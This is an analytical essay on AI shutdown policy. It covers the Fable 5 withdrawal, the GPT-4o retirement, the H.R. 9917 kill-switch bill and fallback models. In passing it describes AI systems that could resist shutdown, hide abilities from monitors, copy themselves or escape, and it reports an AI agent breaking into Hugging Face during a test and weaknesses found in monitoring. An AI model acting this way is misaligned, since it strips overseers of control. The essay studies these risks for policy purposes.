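Some early customers had more time to use the model. Stripe, a payments company, reported that during early testing Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Losing the model halfway through such a job could delay the work by weeks, but losing it afterwards would be much less disruptive because the finished code keeps working without the model.

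The episode is also a poor test of an emergency shutdown. No AI system was out of control or resisting its operators, and the company that ran the model obeyed the order within hours. The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on servers it or its partners control. But it provides little evidence of how disruptive a shutdown would be after two years of use, or if officials had to shut down every comparable model at once, leaving customers no substitute.

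### GPT-4o, withdrawn after fifteen months

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is a better example of what happens when a company withdraws a model that people have had time to get used to. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for much of the following year. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

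| | GPT-4o | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in public use before removal | About 15 months | 3 days |
| Who decided | OpenAI | US Commerce Department |
| Reason | Replacement by a newer model | A reported jailbreak |
| Substitutes | GPT-5 and rival models | Opus 4.8 and rival models |
| Time until it returned | A few days, for paying subscribers | 19 days |
| What led to its return | Users' complaints | New safeguards and government approval |

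Users of GPT-4o had a substitute that OpenAI considered better, but many still wanted the old model back. A newer model may score higher on every test and still be a poor replacement for someone who has learned how the old one behaves. Switching is therefore harder than the number of available models suggests.

The two cases differed in more than length of use. OpenAI had made a business decision and could reverse it without admitting any danger, whereas Anthropic's customers could not put the same pressure on the Commerce Department. The complaints might have achieved less if OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to prevent a disaster. Still, a company that has just given in to its customers over a product change has some reason to hesitate before a precautionary shutdown, since it can expect complaints even if the danger is uncertain.

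OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which suggests that most people can move to another model if they have time. But the figure overstates the change, because OpenAI had limited GPT-4o to paying users and offered them newer models by default. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent is several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

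### What makes a system hard to unplug

Oly Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the UK's foreign ministry asked him that question about dangerous AI. He describes six properties that can make a system hard to shut down. It may gain power too fast for anyone to react. Its power or harmful aims may escape notice. It may have backups that keep it running when one part fails. People may depend on it. It may defend itself with weapons, hacking, legal protection or public relations. And it may spread by growing or copying itself.

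Most of these were absent in June 2026. Anthropic's service had plenty of redundancy, since customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but each company could cut off access. The model was not spreading. Anthropic's public objection was a mild example of what Sourbut calls defence, although it came from the company, not the model. The hard part was judging whether there was any danger, and better alarms would have helped with that more than a better shutdown mechanism.

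Most of the damage from both withdrawals came from dependence on the models. Sourbut explains that dependence makes a shutdown harder in two ways. It makes the shutdown less desirable, because everything that relies on the system would be damaged, which is the cost *K* in the formula. It also gives the people who would be harmed a reason to fight the decision, which the formula leaves out. GPT-4o's most attached users were probably a small minority, and removing the model may have done only modest harm overall, but they got it back because they cared far more about it than everyone else did.

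Sourbut expected pressure against shutdowns to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment as from economic need. He included concern for the welfare of AI systems, which he thought was misplaced. GPT-4o fits this prediction well. Businesses that used the model through OpenAI's API kept access to it in August 2025, so much of the pressure came from individuals using ChatGPT.

A commenter on his essay went further and predicted that unplugging widely used AI systems would become unthinkable, even if everyone agreed they had a 1 percent chance of leading to human extinction. By the earlier formula, refusing to unplug them would make sense only if a shutdown did more than a hundredth as much harm as extinction. Even a severe economic crisis would do far less harm than that. If the commenter is right, decision-makers would have to either not really believe the 1 percent figure or consider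 little beyond the immediate harm to their voters and customers.

Sourbut suggests avoiding dependence on unproven systems, or planning ahead to reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o partly did this, since users had notice and had spent six months with its successors.

### How much do businesses and public services rely on AI?

By mid-2026 many organisations were paying a lot for AI. Willison reports that Anthropic told investors 6,000 customers each spent at least $100,000 a year, or at least $600 million in total. Anthropic has also announced agreements that would bring its models into essential services. Tata Consultancy Services is to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and use it to build products for banks, healthcare and the public sector. DXC Technology plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

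These figures measure spending and plans. A bank could spend millions on a model that drafts reports and lose little without it, while a hospital might spend very little on one that schedules its operating theatres and struggle without it. To estimate dependence, researchers would need to know how much work stops when a model becomes unavailable and how long people take to resume it by other means.

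The shutdown of Fable 5 offers a way to measure part of this. The payments company Ramp uses the bills of 70,000 companies to estimate which AI models businesses use. Weekly records like these could show whether firms that had started using Fable 5 moved to Opus 4.8, switched to a rival or spent less between June 12 and July 1. An unplanned outage at a large AI provider would be a harder test, because firms could lose access to the provider's older models as well. Researchers could compare firms with a second provider and firms without one.

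AI developers may be among the users most dependent on AI. One risk threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems that the major AI companies use extensively in their own work. In a shutdown, such a company would have to switch off a system that its engineers were using to build the next one, and perhaps to check whether the next one was safe. It would bear much of the resulting disruption, while most of the harm from waiting too long could fall on other people.

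## The AI kill-switch proposals of 2026

A company that decides whether to shut down its own AI system may give too little weight to the harm that delay would do to others. One remedy is to let the government give the order. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026 with export controls aimed at foreign users. Over the next few months, politicians proposed more direct powers.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

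The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) uses two main tests to decide which systems and companies it covers. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

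The bill would require a covered company to keep the ability to stop its model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them every year.

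Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. That is slow for an emergency power, because DHS cannot respond to an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios. That alert would help OpenAI respond, but the 15-day rule would still let the company wait until after the break-in to tell DHS.

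### When DHS could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if the system

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- hides an ability, intention or action from the people or tools monitoring it,
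- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill classes as loss of control, or
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

Only the last of these requires harm, so DHS could act on early signs of trouble, though an incident must already have occurred. In the earlier example, where a disaster was 100 times as bad as a shutdown, a 10 percent chance of disaster was easily enough to justify a shutdown. But DHS could hardly find that an incident had occurred based on a 10 percent suspicion. The bill mentions a "credible risk" only when listing what CISA should consider in writing the rules.

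The definition of loss of control is also very broad. An AI agent that misunderstands its instructions and deletes the wrong files could count as pursuing a goal nobody intended, so DHS would have broad discretion over when to step in. Klaassen and Frazier argue that kill-switch plans leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. H.R. 9917 is clearer about who decides than about when using the switch is justified.

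A company that receives an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's files and records, and notify affected users where it can. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got its first reply. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and DHS would have to explain it to Congress.

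Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine could be about 14 times that. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $178 million a day in July. If a model brought in more than about a ninth of that, paying the maximum fine would cost Anthropic less than losing the model's sales. The bill would also let the Attorney General sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore than a fine.

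The bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Other proposals in America and Britain

On September 24, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues list two other recent kill-switch proposals: Senate bill S. 5417 and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18.

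Congress is also considering whether to limit state regulation of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress passed a kill-switch law and then removed other safeguards, it would repeat the mistake of dropping floodplain rules for land behind an approved levee. But H.R. 9917 does not excuse developers from any other precaution, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law.

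By contrast, the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection in the headline is that a British switch would not stop American superintelligence.

This is a fair point about systems running in America, but Britain could still cut off access to them at home. British hospitals and banks that use American models could also lose them on the US government's orders, as every foreign user of Fable 5 did in June, and a British switch would not prevent that. Britain would then suffer some of the harm from a shutdown without having any say in it, which gives it a reason to invest in fallbacks even if it never builds a switch.

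### Narrow and broad ways to stop a system

The government can ask for a small intervention or a very large one. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that an operator could block one internet address or cut connections between many, and could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, cutting off their access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has left its intended environment without anyone noticing may require several broader steps at once and involve more companies.

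Suppose a disaster would cause 200 units of harm. A narrow step causes 1 unit and has a 60 percent chance of preventing the disaster, while a broad shutdown causes 40 and has a 95 percent chance. The narrow step is worth taking if the danger has even a 1 percent chance of being real. The broad shutdown is better than the narrow step only if that chance is above about 56 percent. An operator with both options can therefore act on a weaker warning than one who can only shut everything down.

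Under H.R. 9917, CISA would have to consider a graduated system, starting with measures such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. These are like the Houston gates, which staff could open a little at a time.

Some shutdowns could be automatic. Refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and according to Axios, OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic switch acts without delay, but it depends entirely on the alarm that triggers it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which have since been fixed. Alarms can also be false. Ten false alarms would cause losses of 10 units if each shutdown caused a loss of 1, and 400 if each caused a loss of 40, so automatic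 shutdowns suit a company's internal agents better than a service that millions of people use.

### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

People who ask why nobody can just unplug a dangerous AI system often mean cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. The paper ranks cutting the power last among six possible responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The table lists the six and compares them with the powers in H.R. 9917.

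| Response | Who would carry it out | Could DHS order it under H.R. 9917? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm running the system | No, though covered companies must report incidents they know of |
| Disconnect the system or cancel its access to accounts | Developer or cloud provider | Probably, if the company is covered |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Yes, if the company is covered |
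| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | Only if the operator is itself covered |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | No |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | No |

The last three responses matter if the developer will not or cannot act. A data centre's operator might refuse to shut it down or be impossible to reach, and getting a court order takes time. Disconnecting the site from the internet could involve many private companies, and the legal powers to compel them are unsuitable, untested or both. Even if a utility agreed to cut the power, the site might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

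Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Their analysis concerns a moderately dangerous system in a known location. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe, but in anything less, cutting the power is not a reliable quick remedy.

AI chips that run only with a valid licence could avoid some of these delays. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed them in 2024. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against tampering. If the licence needed regular renewal, a system would shut down whenever officials could not agree to renew it. This would help in an emergency, but a missed renewal could also needlessly cut off a hospital's access to AI.

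### Systems just outside the line

A rule with a threshold can push activity just beyond it. In the United States, for example, the official floodplain boundary may have led people to build houses just outside it. H.R. 9917 would not cover several kinds of AI system.

The bill applies to systems offered to other people, so it would exempt models that a company uses only internally. It may not cover the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent that broke in combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not released. The break-in also began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. DHS could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's computers, but OpenAI would have grounds to disagree.

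New models might also fall outside the law. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, DHS could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw it until 2027. If the test counts all of a company's large models together, Anthropic's older ones would probably have brought Fable 5 within the law. CISA could settle this when it updates the definitions. It would also have to monitor the $100 million training-cost threshold, because a system that costs $120 million to train would fall below it if cloud prices dropped by a quarter.

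Colgan and colleagues describe a case to show when officials would most want to cut the power. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it in rented data-centre space. The model then gets into the systems of several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and the original developer has no control over the adapted version. The bill would probably miss this case because the firm may earn far less than $500 million from the model.

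The largest gap is for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Congressman Ted Lieu has said the bill as written would not affect these models, because developers cannot fix them once they are on the internet.

None of this shows that the thresholds would change anyone's behaviour. Large AI companies can already withdraw their models, so the bill would change little for them, and few would train a smaller model just to avoid it. Their customers may have more reason to avoid it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about keeping businesses running. A bank worried about a federal shutdown might choose an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where DHS could not switch it off. If many firms did this, the law would move activity to systems that nobody can recall. Weekly spending records like Ramp's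 could show whether such a shift followed the law, though firms also choose open-weight models because they are cheaper or more private.

### Does the bill limit dependence?

H.R. 9917 would require developers to be able to stop an AI system, but it would not limit how heavily a hospital, bank or government office may rely on one, or require any of them to keep a way of working without it.

The bill comes closest to doing so in its instructions to CISA, which must consider whether companies should be able to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. CISA must also consider the risk that a shutdown or a lesser measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently saw the problem, but CISA could consider it and still decide to do nothing.

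Companies would not have to practise shutdowns, either. DHS would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one, so the first full test of the switch could come during an emergency. The Corps had not used its Birds Point floodway for 74 years when it had to decide whether to blow up the levee. A company can hardly prove it has maintained the ability to shut down its AI if it has never tried, so CISA could perhaps add drills to its rules.

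The bill also gives little weight to the harm a shutdown would do. An emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that covers the danger but not the disruption from a shutdown. A careful Secretary would consider both anyway. But DHS would not pay for the disruption, and the bill offers customers no compensation, so an official who feared blame for a disaster might order a shutdown too readily. Customers' complaints would discourage shutdowns, more strongly as customers came to depend more on AI.

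Other proposals share these faults. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. A switch is most likely to produce a levee effect if nobody has tested it and using it would leave the AI system's users with no substitute. A company planning a release may see such a switch as protection, but officials would find it hard to use.

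### Has the promise of a switch reassured anyone?

In Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, Mark Beall, a supporter of the bill, says that developers who can shut their systems down will "ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets". He offers this as an argument for the bill, but it also describes how a safeguard could increase exposure.

Beall's remark shows that a supporter of a switch expects it to encourage deployment. But it is a prediction, and someone trying to win over the AI industry has an obvious reason to promise it faster growth. We would need evidence from developers to know whether he is right. Even if he is, faster deployment might be worthwhile if the switch worked well and the new uses were valuable enough.

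Other supporters made a weaker version of the same connection. Representative Moran, the bill's co-sponsor, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and that stewardship means making sure people can still control it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the bill to having a foot ready at the brake as companies deploy advanced systems. Both treat control and progress as compatible, but neither suggests that companies should go faster because they have a switch.

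President Trump's remark that people "always have something to stop them" is the best example of an official expressing confidence in a switch. He described a little piece of gear that could stop a robot he didn't like. The remark suggests he thinks a shutdown would be easy, which the research on electricity contradicts. But there is no evidence that this belief has changed any of his decisions about AI, and his administration had shut down two models three months before Axios reported the remark.

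Companies also market kill switches as reassurance. Salesforce advertises that its Agent Kill Switch will work even if an agent tries to bypass it. Customers who believe this might give agents more important work, and that may be why the product sells. Testing whether customers give agents more important work would require records of what they let their agents do before and after buying the switch.

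The public does not seem complacent. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. The poll came nearly two months after Lieu introduced his bill, but it can't show whether the bill reassured people, because most had probably never heard of it and a summer of widely reported AI incidents may have alarmed them. A better test would tell a random half of the respondents that Congress had passed a kill-switch law, then ask everyone whether hospitals should let AI schedule operations. If those told about the law were more willing, the law would have reassured them, although hospitals might still decide differently.

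There is one explicit prediction that a switch would speed up deployment, and several statements treat a switch as a source of comfort. No direct evidence yet shows that a promised switch has led a company to deploy more widely or the public to worry less.

### Why a switch may still be worth having

A shutdown can be worth ordering even when it causes large losses. With the earlier figures of 40 for a shutdown and 200 for a disaster, officials who knew a disaster was coming could reduce losses by 160 if they had a working switch, but without one they could not stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that supports the bill, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

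A legal process would also be better than improvisation. In June, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind it. Under H.R. 9917, DHS would have to identify an incident, report its reasons to Congress and defend the order in court if the company challenged it. The bill would keep companies' confidential submissions out of public records, so outsiders might still learn little.

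Writing shutdown rules may also reveal how dependent people have become on AI. To notify everyone affected by a shutdown, a developer needs to know who they are, including people who use the model through another company's product. To judge the risk to critical infrastructure, CISA would have to ask hospitals and power companies what would stop working. Their answers would show where fallbacks are missing, which would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a shutdown.

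The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that such a device would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. Doomsday seems an exaggeration, but a switch could certainly do harm if someone stole control of it or triggered it by mistake. If that had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be 0.01 units a year when a shutdown did 1 unit of harm, and 0.4 units a year when it did 40. Growing dependence on AI therefore makes an accidental shutdown worse, as well as making a deliberate one harder to order. Having something to fall back on would reduce both problems.

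### Switching to a weaker, safer model

A proposal known as safe fallback would replace a dangerous AI system with a weaker but more trustworthy substitute until engineers had fixed the problem. Regulators would require AI providers to prepare the substitute in advance. It could be an older model, ordinary software or people, depending on the use.

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI model to watch for cyberattacks, and the model's provider gets a credible report that copies of the model are helping to plan one. The provider warns every customer who uses the model for this work and sends their requests to an older model, for which it has already adapted the instructions. The company brings in human security experts to check the older model's work, and the provider watches its other services more closely. The company and the provider have both rehearsed these steps. When the provider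 has dealt with the threat, it restores the newer model.

There is a precedent in the rule that hospitals must keep a backup power supply, which regulators do not leave to each hospital's judgement. They have a reason not to leave decisions about backups to AI providers either, since providers would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Even ordinary faults can take hours to repair. In February 2024, GPT-4 began producing nonsense, and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. A delay that long is tolerable for a student using an AI tutor, but not for a hospital that uses AI to set drug doses.

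A fallback can make it worthwhile to shut a system down on weaker warnings. Suppose again that a shutdown costs 40 units and ignoring a correct warning costs 200. The operator should then shut down only if the warning has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, and so should ignore one with a 10 percent chance. If one such warning comes every ten years, ignoring them loses an average of 2 units a year. If an older model can keep enough of the work going to reduce the cost of a shutdown to 10 units, the threshold falls to 5 percent. The operator should then shut the system down at each warning, which costs an average of 1 unit a year. The fallback is therefore worth having if it costs less than 1 unit a year to maintain.

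Keeping an older model ready as a fallback could be expensive. The provider would need enough computing power to move all its customers to that model at short notice. It could reuse the chips from the newer model, but not if the emergency had closed the data centre. Customers would have to test their work on both models and train staff for the switch. Anthropic already switches models on a small scale when it sends a suspicious request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, though moving one conversation is much easier than moving every customer at once.

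The comparison with a generator is also imperfect, because a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, while an older model gives different and often worse answers. As customers build more ambitious products around the newest model, the old one may no longer be able to run them. The provider could upgrade the fallback, but a more capable fallback may be more dangerous. Two models from the same company may also share a flaw, in which case switching would achieve little. A fallback that came from a rival company or relied on people would be less likely to fail in the same way, but it would be harder to prepare.

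A good fallback might encourage people to rely on AI more. If use doubled in the last example, a shutdown would cause a loss of 20 units and a disaster a loss of 400. The average loss would return to 2 units a year, the same as before the fallback existed, but people would get twice as much use out of AI. The threshold would stay at 5 percent, so the operator would be just as willing to use the switch. This depends on the fallback growing with use. If customers doubled their use and let the fallback decay until a shutdown caused a loss of 80 units, the threshold would return to 20 percent. The operator would then ignore the same warnings as before and lose an average of 4 units a year, twice as much as with no fallback.
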